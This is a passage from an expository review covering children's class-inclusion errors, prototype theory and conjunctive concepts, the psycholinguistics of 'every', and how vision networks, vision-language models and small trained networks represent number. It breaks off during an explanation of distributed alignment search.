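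*The class inclusion question* (Politzer, 2016) reviews more than seventy years of research on how children answer when asked whether a bunch contains more flowers or more of one kind of flower. By convention, an age group passes once half of its members say "more flowers", and Western schoolchildren on average reach that point between the ages of eight and nine. This is surprisingly late, because three-year-olds can already accept that one thing has both a specific name and a general one. Younger children's errors could come from their categories, the wording of the question, or the explicit reasoning it requires.

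### A missing logic of classes

Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder attributed the error to children's reasoning. In their account, understanding classes means being able to combine them (asters plus tulips make flowers) and separate them again (flowers minus asters leaves tulips). A child who has mastered both operations can think about the asters while keeping the whole class of flowers in mind. A younger child loses the class of flowers once she mentally separates out the asters, so she can compare them only with the tulips. She then reports, correctly, that there are more asters than tulips.

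There is good evidence that children asked to compare a group with a larger category containing it compare it with the rest of that category instead. In a study by Ahr and Youniss that Politzer describes, six- to eight-year-olds saw four dogs and four cats, and about half said there were as many dogs as animals. With eight dogs and no cats, most said "more dogs", as if they had looked for other animals and found none.

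Piaget wanted to know whether children understood that the whole *must* outnumber the part, so he asked them to justify their answers and tried to change their minds. Politzer distinguishes this insight from the simpler judgement that one particular picture contains more flowers than asters. He accepts that Piaget's question may be a fair test of the insight if the child also gives reasons, but denies that it is a fair test of the simpler judgement, which is what most later researchers used it for.

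### Which flowers?

Politzer thinks the word "flowers" causes the difficulty. People often use the name of a broad class to mean only the part of it they have not named separately. The slogan "Don't buy a car, buy a Saab" makes sense because "car" means a car of any other make. Similarly, a child who has just heard "asters" may take "flowers" to mean the other flowers.

To test this, Politzer asked 30 French children aged about seven to point at things in pictures, without asking about number. When he first asked for the flowers (or, in another picture, the fruit), 27 pointed to all the flowers (or all the fruit). When he asked for the asters (or the bananas) just before asking for the flowers (or the fruit), only 16 pointed to all of them, and the other 14 pointed only to the tulips (or the apples).

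McGarrigle argued in *Interpreting inclusion* (1978) that inclusion itself may not be what makes class-inclusion questions hard for children. In one of his experiments, six-year-olds saw four cows lying down, three black and one white. They did better when asked to compare the black cows with the "sleeping cows" than with the "cows", although all the cows were asleep. In another, five-year-olds saw three black horses, one white horse, two black cows and two white cows. Most of them failed the question "Are there more black horses or more cows?", which involves no inclusion because no horse is a cow. Their comments suggested that they were comparing the black horses with the black cows.

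Ellen Markman showed seven-year-olds four small dogs and two big ones, and asked whether the owner of the baby dogs or the owner of the dogs would have more pets. None passed. When she replaced "the dogs" with "the family", more than half did. One explanation is that "the family" is unambiguous, because people don't use it to mean only part of a family. Markman also thought that the relations between parents and children help a child to keep the whole in mind. Politzer tested that idea on 36 five-year-olds by comparing closely organised collections, such as a jazz orchestra, with loose ones, such as a bag of marbles. The error rates were 28.5% and 27.1%, which suggests that the noun helps children regardless of how closely the collection is organised.

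In his largest experiment, with 386 children, Politzer tried to remove the ambiguity. Some children first pointed to each class in the picture. Others heard a question that named all three classes, such as "Are there more pears or more bananas or more fruit?", and some had both kinds of help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Age | Usual question | Usual question after pointing | Three classes named | Three classes named after pointing |
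|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6 | – | – | 52.0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 55.9 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 61.3 | 38.7 | 96.6 |
| 8 | 42.4 | – | – | 97.0 |

The help also carried over. When seven-year-olds got the usual question second, after a version with some help, 62% answered it correctly.

These effects are large, but word order also matters. In a further experiment with six-year-olds, 26 of 48 answered correctly when "fruit" came in the middle or at the end of the question, but only 5 of 23 did when it came first. A follower of Piaget could also reply that pointing to and naming the three classes does part of the task for the child, who cannot yet keep them in mind unaided. The experiments show that many five-year-olds can compare a part with the whole when they have help, which is more than one would expect from Piaget's account, but they do not establish what the help replaces.

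Politzer's explanation of why children eventually pass without help is more speculative. He suggests that younger children want to show the experimenter that they can count, while eight-year-olds would rather show that they understand logic and double meanings. None of his experiments tests what children think the experimenter wants.

### Right answers from the wrong comparison

Abrahamsen (1981), in *Why Some Modified Class Inclusion Tasks Are Easy for Young Children*, describes a step-by-step procedure that would produce many of these results:

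1. The child divides the picture into separate groups, such as five horses and three dogs.
2. She takes the names in the question one at a time and matches each to the first group that fits. A group that already has a name goes to the back of the queue.
3. Two names may overlap, but they may not cover exactly the same things. If they would, she keeps searching.
4. If any group is left over at the end, she adds it to a name that fits.

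When asked whether there are more horses or more animals, the child matches "horses" to the horses. She then considers the horses last when matching the next word, so she matches "animals" to the dogs and answers that there are more horses. If the question also names the dogs, both groups already have names when she reaches "animals". She tries the horses, finds that "horses" already names exactly that group, and adds the dogs. This gives her eight animals, so she answers correctly.

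An experimenter shows a child four horses, two dogs, two cats and two pigs, and asks whether there are more horses or more animals. The child first takes "animals" to mean the dogs, then includes the leftover cats and pigs. She compares the four horses with these six other animals and says "more animals". Her answer is right, but she has never compared the horses with all the animals. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a child understands class inclusion, unless the experimenter has ruled out this way of reaching it.

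In Abrahamsen's model, older children check every group against every name. She fitted the model to the broad pattern of results but did not test its steps against detailed records of what children do.

### How children learn the answer

Siegler and Svetina (2006), in *What leads children to adopt new strategies?*, studied how five-year-olds learn to solve these problems. The children heard explanations of an adult's correct answers. Some explanations were empirical, based on what can be seen in the display, and others were logical, based on the relation between the classes. Children learned more from the logical explanations and kept learning for longer, which is surprising if young children trust what they can see over abstract reasons. Once they discovered how to solve the problems, they rarely returned to their earlier approach.

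A likely reason is that counting answers the question for only one picture, whereas "asters are a kind of flower" also applies to the next. The logical explanation also tells children that "flowers" includes the asters, so its success fits Politzer's account and the idea that children are learning logic equally well. Counting can work too if it forces a child to notice a contradiction. Judd and Mervis had five-year-olds count the balls (two), the bear (one) and all the toys (three), and repeat the counting whenever they then said that there were more balls than toys. Afterwards, more than 80% answered a new question correctly, compared with a few per cent before the training.

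Adults do not have to count. According to the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, a mature reasoner notices that one class includes the other and applies the rule that the wider class has more members. They think children can grasp the inclusion but that the visible difference between five asters and three tulips distracts them. The adults' reasoning would be set-theoretic in the strict sense, since it relies on inclusion and not on any estimate of number. The rule also requires at least one flower that is not an aster. Politzer objects that distraction cannot explain why naming the tulips helps, since that makes neither the inclusion more obvious nor the difference in number less obvious.

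### Putting hidden rabbits in order

Piaget believed that children under about seven lack systematic methods. When he asked them to arrange sticks by length, they moved them around by trial and error. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025) made this kind of test harder. On a touch screen, 123 children aged four to nine had to arrange six cartoon rabbits by height while a wall hid everything but the rabbits' feet. A child could pick any two rabbits, and the two swapped places only if they were in the wrong order.

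The children got 39% of the arrangements right, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Some used two methods known in computer science, selection sort and shaker sort. Nobody had taught them either method during the experiment, but 67 children produced a recognisable stretch of at least one. In selection sort, a child compares the rabbit in the first place with each of the others in turn, which brings the shortest to the front, and then does the same from the second place onwards. This always works, and for six rabbits it takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. In shaker sort, a child compares neighbours from left to right and then back again.

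The evidence is much weaker for the youngest children. Recognisable methods appeared in 54% of trials by nine-year-olds and 26% by five-year-olds, but in only 3% by four-year-olds. That 3% works out at two trials, and the examples in the paper suggest that one child was responsible for both. In the popular article *Your child’s mess might be a sign of sophisticated algorithmic thinking*, Kidd (2025) writes that the greater difficulty prompted children to look for strategies, but she and her co-authors acknowledge in the research paper that they could not test this directly because they did not vary the difficulty. The older view still has support when children can see the objects. In *The Development of Size Sequencing Skills*, McGonigle-Chalmers and Kusel (2019) put the age at which children spontaneously arrange things in strict order of size at around seven.

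Children also seem to find rules from an early age. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026) showed children in the United States and Tsimane' children in the Bolivian Amazon a few examples of a pattern, then asked them to continue it with new symbols or at a new length. The children's answers, including those of children with no schooling, seemed to follow hidden rules rather than simple associations.

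These findings about explicit procedures make it less plausible that children fail the flower question because they cannot yet be systematic about anything. But the findings provide little evidence about how children represent categories, because a child can order rabbits by height without treating any rabbit as a member of two classes.

### Better and worse examples

Children's answers to the class inclusion question also depend on which animals are in the picture. Carson and Abrahamson found that children did better with five dogs and three bees than with five flies and three horses. Politzer attributes this to language, since "animals" is a natural way to refer to some horses but an odd way to refer to some bees. Abrahamsen allows that some children may instead not count bees as animals. If shown five bees and three dogs, such a child would find three animals and answer "more bees". She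 would be reasoning correctly from a category that has different members from an adult's.

Adults agree that bees are animals, but they too treat some members of a category as better examples than others. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was, and their ratings largely agreed. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis then asked people to list the attributes of items, and found that typical members shared more attributes with the rest of their category. A robin flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do. Rosch's work led to prototype theory, which holds that people represent a category by a summary of its typical features and judge new things by how closely they match it.

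People can find some members of a category more typical than others even when the category has a strict definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found that people rate 3 as a better odd number than 447, although they know that every whole number is either odd or not. Typicality therefore doesn't show that categories are not sets, even though a set has no better or worse members. Doubt about membership is better evidence. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) found that people disagreed with one another about whether borderline items belonged to categories, and sometimes changed their own answers when asked again a month later.

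### Striped apples

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith (1981), in *On the adequacy of prototype theory as a theory of concepts*, objected that prototype theory handles combined concepts badly. They examined a version of the theory based on fuzzy sets, in which membership is a number between 0 and 1. The usual rule for combining two fuzzy sets is to take the smaller value. Suppose a striped apple scores 0.6 as an apple, because most apples have no stripes, and 0.9 as a striped thing. The rule gives it 0.6 as a striped apple, but its score should be higher than that, because it is an excellent example of a striped apple and a less typical example of an apple.

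Fuzzy set theory can also give the wrong result when one category is said to fall within another. It counts "all grizzly bears live in North America" as true only if nothing scores higher as a grizzly bear than as a resident of North America. Osherson and Smith imagine a squirrel on Mars, which scores slightly above 0 as a grizzly bear because it is furry and has four legs, but 0 as a resident of North America. The squirrel therefore makes the sentence false, although a squirrel cannot be a counterexample to a claim about bears. Osherson and Smith suggest that people may use prototypes to identify things quickly and a separate core of the concept to reason.

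Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee (1995) replied that typicality and membership need different scales. A striped apple is an unusual apple but completely an apple, so its membership in the category "apple" is 1, and combining that with its membership in "striped" causes no problem. This answers the striped-apple objection to fuzzy sets, but only if people's judgements of *membership* obey the rules of sets.

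### Chess as a sport

In *Overextension of conjunctive concepts* (1988), James Hampton asked people whether items belonged to each of two categories and to a combination of them, such as "sports which are games". People often placed an item in the combination but not in both of the separate categories. In the best-known case, they tended to say that chess is not a sport, but that it is a sport which is a game.

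If sports and games are treated as sets, the sports which are games are the things in both sets, so anyone who counts chess as a sport which is a game must also count it as a sport. The same constraint holds for fuzzy sets, where an item's degree of membership in the combination is the smaller of its degrees of membership in the two sets and so cannot exceed either.

Hampton proposed that people merge the features of the two categories into a single composite prototype. Chess has so many of the merged features, such as rules, opponents and a winner, that they make up for its lack of physical exertion. Similarity can also explain violations of inclusion that he reported in 1982. People agreed that chairs are furniture and that car seats are chairs, but not that car seats are furniture. A car seat resembles other chairs because people sit on it, while chairs resemble other furniture partly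 because they stand in rooms. Because these resemblances differ, people can accept the first two statements without accepting the third.

Such results might reflect how people use language, as the children's results may. "Chairs are furniture" could mean that chairs normally are, in the way that "birds fly" is true despite penguins. Martin Jönsson and Hampton (2006) tested sentences with "all". People often accepted that all sofas have backrests but not that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do, although the second claim follows from the first. People may also use "all" loosely, but this finding makes it harder to attribute every such result to a missing "all".

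### One group or two

Most linguists describe the meaning of "every aster is a flower" as a relation between two sets, with the set of asters included in the set of flowers. Several members of the team that studied "most" have tested whether speakers understand such sentences this way.

In *The mental representation of universal quantifiers*, Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues (2021) compared how people understand "each" and "every". They showed people dots of three sizes and three colours, and asked them to judge sentences such as "each big dot is blue" or "every big dot is blue". On some trials, after the picture disappeared, people also had to estimate how many big dots there had been. Their estimates were better after "every" than after "each", although the two sentences are true of the same pictures. The researchers conclude that people attend to the dots one at a time after "each" and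 as a group after "every". Knowlton, Halberda and colleagues, in *Individuals versus ensembles and each versus every*, report that the choice of word also affects how well people detect changes in a display, and Papafragou and her co-authors found a similar effect with sounds.

If "every" expresses a relation between two sets, people should form two groups when they hear it. For "every big circle is blue", the two groups might be the big circles and the blue things. They might also be the big circles and the big blue circles, since the sentence is true exactly when those two groups are the same. Or people might form only one group, the big circles, and check whether everything in it is blue.

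Knowlton, Pietroski and colleagues (2023), in *Psycholinguistic evidence for restricted quantification*, tested these possibilities in a series of experiments. In one, 48 adults saw up to 48 circles for one second, judged a sentence of this kind, and then estimated how many big, blue or big blue circles there had been. The researchers also asked them similar questions before showing the picture, to find out the best they could do.

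After judging the sentence, people estimated the number of big circles about as well as when they had known the question in advance. They did much worse on the blue circles and on the big blue ones. The poor estimates for big blue circles are surprising because half of the sentences were true, and in those pictures every big circle was blue, so anyone who knew the number of big circles could have given the same number for the big blue ones.

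The experiment concerns the meaning of a word, so it bears on categories only indirectly. Its result might also have an explanation that does not depend on meaning: only big circles can make the sentence false, so ignoring the others saves effort however one understands "every". Knowlton and colleagues rely on the interface transparency thesis, which holds that people prefer procedures that match a sentence's meaning. They point out that people can track two or even three groups at once, so participants could have formed a second group.

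If they are right, understanding "every" involves representing a group but not comparing sets. The viewer also doesn't have to represent the group as a set with definite members. Knowlton and colleagues note in the earlier paper that people can take in the approximate number or average size of a group without representing each of its members.

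## Number-sensitive units in vision networks

Artificial networks that process images can also carry rough information about how many things are in a group. These networks consist of layers of units, and each unit computes a single number, its activation, from the layer before. A unit is tuned to a numerosity if its activation peaks at that number of items and falls off on either side. For example, a unit tuned to ten is most active for ten dots, slightly less active for nine or eleven, and hardly active for forty.

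### How tuned units support a comparison

A single tuned unit can't show which of two pictures has more dots, because a unit tuned to ten may respond equally to five dots and to twenty. A group of units with different preferences can. Suppose three units prefer 5, 10 and 20 dots and have these activations:

| Dots in the picture | Unit preferring 5 | Unit preferring 10 | Unit preferring 20 | Last unit minus first |
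|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The final column increases with the number of dots, so the picture with the higher value has more dots. The procedure doesn't count the dots or pair them off. Real activations also vary with the size and position of the dots, which can easily hide the difference between 10 and 12 dots but rarely the difference between 10 and 20. If each activation depends only on the ratio between the number of dots and the unit's preferred number, doubling the number of dots in both pictures shifts the same pattern to units with higher preferred numbers. The comparison stays equally hard, which is the ratio effect.

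In experiments, a linear probe takes the network's activations for two pictures and picks the one with more dots. The network itself makes no comparison, so a high score shows only that number is easy to read from the activations.

Units can also encode number without responding most strongly to a particular one. In summation coding, a unit's activation rises or falls steadily as the number of items grows, and a weighted sum of these activations can also give an estimate of the number.

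### Networks that never learned to count

In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a generative model, a network that learns to reproduce the images it receives, on pictures of groups of items. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that number-selective units emerged in the model's deepest layer and behaved much like cells recorded in the parietal cortex of monkeys.

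In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found units tuned to particular numbers in a network trained only to recognise objects. The training pictures varied in number, so the network might have picked up number from them. In 2021, however, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found such units in untrained networks with random weights. This is plausible because random filters still respond to edges and spots, and a unit that adds up their responses will usually receive a different total from ten dots than from five.

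Untrained networks may differ from trained ones in how they arrange information about number. Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to classify photographs and saved a copy after each of 90 passes through the training set. They showed every copy pictures of one to nine items and measured how similar its activation vectors were for each pair of numbers. If the network represents number as people do, the vectors for close numbers should be more alike than those for distant numbers. This pattern was absent early in training but emerged later, as did the ratio effect.

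That could be consistent with Kim's result, despite the apparent conflict, because the two methods measure different things. A similarity score gives weight to every unit in the layer, whereas a classifier can rely on the few that are useful. An untrained network could therefore contain information about number that a classifier can read, even if most differences between the network's vectors come from something else.

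### Ruling out area and density

A unit that seems tuned to number may be responding to another visual property that changes with number. Ten dots usually cover more of the picture than five, have a longer total outline, and produce a different average brightness. They also usually spread over a wider region or sit closer together.

When experimenters vary the number of dots in a picture, they can hold some of its other visual properties constant, but never all at once. If every dot has the same size, total area grows in proportion to the number of dots, n. If total area stays the same, each dot has to shrink as n grows, and the combined circumference of the dots still grows in proportion to √n. If the dots have to fit in a region of fixed size, they become more crowded as n grows. Researchers therefore use several sets of pictures, each with a different control, and look for units that respond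 to number in the same way in all of them.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, followed this approach with AlexNet, a 2012 network that number researchers often use. One set of pictures controlled the size of the dots, another their total area and a third their spatial extent. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a statistically significant effect on its activation (p < 0.01) but neither the picture set nor its interaction with number did. In the fifth layer of an untrained AlexNet, 7.7% of units met this criterion, or about 3,300 of 43,264. Roughly 420 would meet it by chance if number affected none of them.

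A unit with a modest sensitivity to area can pass this criterion if the test is too weak to detect it. Testing whether a classifier still works when area changes is more convincing. Cho and colleagues fitted a classifier to one set of pictures, froze it, and tried it on new pictures in which total dot area rose with number, was balanced across numbers, or fell. In all three cases, it decoded number more accurately from trained networks than from untrained ones.

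They also varied colour and background, which changes contrast. In eight such conditions, including grey, red-and-blue and multicoloured dots, classifiers for the untrained network picked the larger group on 79.5% to 84.7% of trials. Training the network raised accuracy by 0.9 to 6.4 percentage points. Wang and Varma controlled total area in one set of pictures and total circumference in another, and ResNet-50 showed the ratio effect in both. The effect was weaker when each picture mixed shapes and sizes, or when the pictures were clip art from the web.

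### When number and proportion disagree

By the usual measures, training AlexNet on photographs barely changes its sensitivity to number. After Cho and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, the share of number-selective units fell from 7.7% to 5.7%, although the remaining ones were more sharply tuned. When the dots were white on black, accuracy at choosing the larger group rose from 84.5% to 85.4%.

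The researchers then made a harder test from 18,000 pictures of black and white dots, with up to 30 dots in each, covering all 495 possible combinations of black and white. The classifier now had to choose the picture with the higher *proportion* of white dots. In some pairs, that picture had fewer white dots. For example, four white dots out of six is a higher proportion than ten out of twenty. On such pairs, the classifier scored 49.9% with the untrained AlexNet, which is chance, and 60.6% with the trained one. When number and proportion agreed, the scores were 76.9% and 78.9%. Young children also do badly when number and proportion conflict, and improve with age.

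To explain the difference, Cho and colleagues examined how each network arranges the two quantities. They averaged the activation vectors of all pictures with the same number of dots, which gave 30 average vectors, and found the main direction in which these spread out. They did the same for seven levels of proportion. In AlexNet, number varied mostly along a line and proportion mostly within a plane. The angle between them could range from 0°, where the line lies inside the plane and any change along it would look like a change in proportion, to 90°, where the two are fully separate.

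The angle between the number line and the proportion plane was 5.8° before training and 31.6° after it. Removing all variation within the plane leaves a fraction of the number line equal to the sine of this angle, or about 10% before training and 52% after.

The second measure was the overlap between activations for different combinations of number and proportion. Pictures with the same combination produce a cloud of points in the space of activations, and the overlap between two clouds ranges from 0 for none to 1 for identical clouds. Training reduced the average overlap from 0.282 to 0.083.

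Cho and colleagues repeated these measurements on eleven other architectures, including transformers. Training increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all of them, but by very different amounts. The angle rose from 1.7° to 39.8° in PoolFormer-S24, but only from 18.1° to 18.8° in UniCL Swin-T. Accuracy on conflicting pairs often improved much more than it did in AlexNet. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, accuracy at judging proportion when it conflicted with the number of white dots rose from 61.9% to 95.0%.

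Results from these architectures also weaken the claim that untrained networks are already good at basic number comparison. With ordinary pairs of two-coloured pictures, classifiers reading activations from untrained networks chose the larger group 93.2% of the time for AlexNet, 97.4% for DenseNet121, 58.9% for EfficientNet-B0 and 64.6% for Vim-S. The trained versions of the last two both scored about 96%. Part of the gap between untrained networks may arise because the researchers read activations from a large middle layer in AlexNet and from the much smaller final vector in the others, but either way, an untrained network does not automatically support good judgements of number.

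### Which training helps

Training on photographs might help because of the labels, the photographs or something more general. The next table shows AlexNet after different kinds of training. The last column gives its accuracy at choosing the picture with more dots when the two differed by only one dot and the one with fewer dots had the higher proportion of white.

| Training | Angle | Overlap | More dots, against proportion |
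|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 58.4% |
| Photographs with correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 68.1% |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 56.8% |
| Labelled photographs, blurred and faint at first, as for infants | 51.9° | 0.084 | 63.1% |
| Photographs, matching two altered copies without labels | 46.8° | 0.065 | 68.4% |
| Random noise, matching copies | 1.6° | 0.561 | 58.2% |
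| Striped gratings, matching copies | 35.5° | 0.211 | 59.4% |
| Computer-generated abstract patterns, matching copies | 58.3° | 0.052 | 72.4% |

Networks can learn to separate number from proportion without labels or photographs. Training on the abstract patterns separated the two better than training on real photographs did, while training on noise or shuffled labels left them more entangled than no training. Cho and colleagues conclude that learning from structured images is enough to separate the quantities, even if nothing in the training concerns number.

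However, the angle does not predict accuracy well. The network that started with blurred photographs has one of the largest angles but only a middling score. The noise-trained network scored 72.5% on the test where proportion conflicted with the number of white dots, compared with 60.6% for the normally trained network. The researchers cannot explain this advantage. The noise-trained network scored only 52.3% when proportion and number agreed, so it did not distinguish proportions well in general.

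They also changed the geometry directly by editing the activations of trained networks. Increasing the overlap made classifiers less accurate. Changing the angle by up to 15° in either direction hardly affected accuracy, but with a wider angle, deleting one quantity did less harm to the reading of the other. Quantities can therefore be read accurately without being independent. The finding about the angle follows partly from geometry, since deleting a plane removes more of any line that lies close to it. The edit that changed overlap also used the correct answers for the test pictures, so it shows how overlap affects a classifier, but a network could not make this edit itself.

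The experiment shows that the count of number-selective units is poor evidence of how well a network represents number. After training, AlexNet had fewer of these units but handled conflicting quantities better. A tuned unit shows that some information about number is present, but whether that information can be read out when other quantities change depends on the whole population of units.

Pretraining on photographs can also make networks worse at counting. Shangguan and colleagues trained networks to count up to ten objects in views from a robot's wrist camera. With a tenth of the data, networks that used only images reached 75.4% accuracy from random weights but 60.6% from ImageNet weights. With all the data, the figures were 97.6% and 91.6%. The researchers suggest that learning to recognise objects had biased the networks towards the background. These networks were trained to give exact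 counts, so the result doesn't contradict Cho's, but it limits how far one can generalise from Cho's.

### How much capacity number needs

Rate-distortion theory, which comes from data compression, may explain why number sense varies in precision. It describes the best possible trade-off between how much information a code carries (the rate, R) and how much the reconstruction differs from the original (the distortion, D). The best code for a limited capacity C minimizes D while keeping R at or below C, so a small C forces it to lose detail.

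D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, applied this to images. (Stoianov and Zorzi are among the co-authors.) They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. Training minimised

D + β |R − C|

where β sets the penalty for missing the target capacity. The 50,000 training images showed between 1 and 50 black squares, with total area roughly constant, and the network received no information about number. The researchers trained versions with 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated that a perfect code for 50 squares needs at least 511 nats. This comes from 13.18 nats for the position and size of each square, minus ln(50!), because it doesn't matter which square is which.

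Linear readouts then estimated the number of squares and judged whether it was above or below 25. Both errors fell along a power law as capacity grew, quickly at first and then more slowly, without reaching zero. For comparison, the researchers trained some networks to report the number.

| Capacity | Training | Average error in squares | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | images only | 5.08 | 0.39 |
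| 50 nats | images and number | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 nats | images only | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 nats | images and number | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The account predicts that a system with less capacity will be less precise, underestimate large groups and depend more on the size of the items. The 50-nat network showed all three effects, and it failed badly when the squares were very small. The 5,000-nat network stayed accurate when D'Amato and colleagues changed the size of the squares or packed them into a smaller region, although they had to refit the readouts. Its units used summation coding, and the activity of most changed steadily between 1 and 50 squares, so an approximate sense of number does not require units tuned to particular numbers.

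When the researchers set the network's number code to a target number, the network generated a picture with about that many squares. The count was accurate for small targets but too low for large ones.

Networks with capacities of 300 to 1,000 nats gave number, size and spacing about the same influence as adults did when choosing which of two groups had more dots. This fits the idea that people differ in capacity, but nobody measured these adults' capacity, and a model with an adjustable setting can match a range of people fairly easily. Earlier work by Cheyette and Piantadosi, which D'Amato and colleagues cite, supports the idea better because it found that people's performance on a spatial memory task predicted how well they estimated number.

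Capacity seems to determine how precise the estimates are, but something else seems to make the errors grow with number. The errors still grew with number at a capacity of 5,000 nats, about ten times the estimated minimum, and even in networks trained to report the number. Familiarity can't explain the pattern here either, because small numbers were no more common than large ones in training.

### Vision-language models

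A vision-language model combines a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with a language model, which uses those vectors to answer in words. It can therefore report a number without researchers having to fit a classifier.

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 artificial pictures of 1 to 100 apples, butterflies or human figures. The four stronger models averaged 77.6% correct and the three weaker ones 21.1%. The stronger models were right 95% of the time for one to four objects, 86% for five to twenty, and 52% for larger numbers. Keeping the objects within a region of fixed perimeter, so that they became more crowded as their number rose, made no significant difference to either set of models. Keeping the objects' total area fixed raised the weaker models' accuracy by 12 points, possibly because the size of each object then indicated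 the number.

All seven models underestimated, on average, when there were more than 50 objects. This looks like the underestimation in low-capacity autoencoders, but the test format may have contributed. The models chose from a list, and the chance level of about 8% implies twelve options, presumably the twelve numbers of objects in the pictures. The largest was 100, so any wrong answer for 100 objects would be too low.

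To find where the models go wrong, Fu and colleagues fitted linear probes to each layer. The probes could read number from early layers of the vision encoder in strong and weak models alike. The difference appeared later, in the language model, where the weaker models lost the information before answering. (Text models, too, can hold a count that they fail to report.)

The choice of images weakens this evidence. Fu and colleagues fitted the probes to pictures of coloured dots of a constant size, so total coloured area rose with number. The probes may have detected area, which the earlier controls were meant to rule out. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, also warn that a probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple artificial images even before the model has processed the input.

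Che and colleagues made pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and copied activations from one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into the other. Until about layer 15 of the language model, copying the activations at the image positions usually changed the answer to the number in the other picture. After that, copying them had less effect, and copying the activations at the last position of the prompt had more, with a peak at layer 23. Information that determines the count therefore moves from the image positions to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The early swaps do not show that the image positions already held a number, because replacing all of them amounts to replacing the picture.

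The errors suggest a graded representation of number. On pictures of one to ten black dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 76% of the time, and about five in six of its mistakes were off by one. Che and colleagues asked the model whether a picture contained a given number of objects, for every number from 0 to 100. It accepted a narrow range of numbers for clear scenes and a wider range for crowded ones.

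These results come from small models with at most about eight billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the largest current systems count. Even among these small models, newer ones are not always better. Che and colleagues also tested the successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored higher than the older model on coloured polygons (70% versus 54%) and realistic objects (89% versus 73%), but slightly lower on plain black dots (73%).

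## Small networks trained to match a quantity

The vision-language models had learned number words from text before being tested on counting dots. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained much smaller networks without number words or numerals. They gave these networks a version of the matching task used with the Pirahã, then searched the networks' activations for a representation of the count.

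Each network receives a sequence of tokens, one at a time. The sequence begins with a start marker, followed by 1 to 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger. The network must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end marker. It learns only by predicting the next token in correct sequences, which contain no label for the quantity. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of the training sequences to test whether the networks could handle new quantities.

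The task has three versions. The multi-object task mixes three kinds of demonstration token, and the single-object task uses one. In both, the response token differs from the demonstration tokens. In the same-object task, the demonstration and response tokens are identical, so only the trigger separates the demonstration phase from the response phase.

The researchers trained two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and some small transformers. A recurrent network updates an internal state after every token, and anything it retains about earlier tokens has to be in that state. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step. Almost all the networks the researchers analysed got more than 99% of trials right in tests that included the four new quantities.

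### One trial under three programs

A network could solve the task in at least three ways. It could keep one counter that goes up with each demonstration and down with each response, and stop at zero. It could keep two counters that both go up, and stop when they are equal. Or it could store no count at all, and at every step go back over the whole sequence, give each demonstration a value of +1 and each response −1, and add them up. With three demonstration tokens, the programs proceed like this:

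| Latest token | One counter | Two counters | Fresh sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Second demonstration | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Third demonstration | 3 | 3 and 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Trigger | 3 | 3 and 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| First response | 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Second response | 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Third response | 0, stop | 3 and 3, stop | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, stop |

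All three also need to record whether the trigger has appeared, which the researchers call the phase. None of them pairs a particular response with a particular demonstration. The single counter comes close to doing so, because after the trigger it equals the number of demonstrations that still lack a response.

The programs always give the same answers, but they behave differently if someone changes the internal state during a trial. Suppose one run has just received three demonstrations, and another has had one demonstration, the trigger and one response, so it is about to stop. In a network with a single counter, copying the counter from the first run into the second changes its value from 0 to 3, so the second run should produce three more responses. In a network with two counters, copying only the demonstration count gives the second run a demonstration count of 3 and a response count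 of 1, so it should produce two more responses. Copying only the response count gives it a demonstration count of 1 and a response count of 0, so it should produce one more.

### Distributed alignment search

To make such a swap, researchers first have to find the count, which may be spread across several units. For example, a network could have two units whose activations are *count + phase* and *count − phase*, where the phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. When the count is 2 after the trigger, the activations are 3 and 1. In another run, with a count of 5 before the trigger, both activations are 5.

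Half the sum of the two activations always equals the count, and half their difference always equals the phase. Copying only the first unit from the second run into the first gives 5 and 1, which corresponds to a count of 3 and a nonexistent phase of 2. Replacing the first run's half-sum with the second run's and keeping its half-difference gives 6 and 4, the correct activations for a count of 5 after the trigger.

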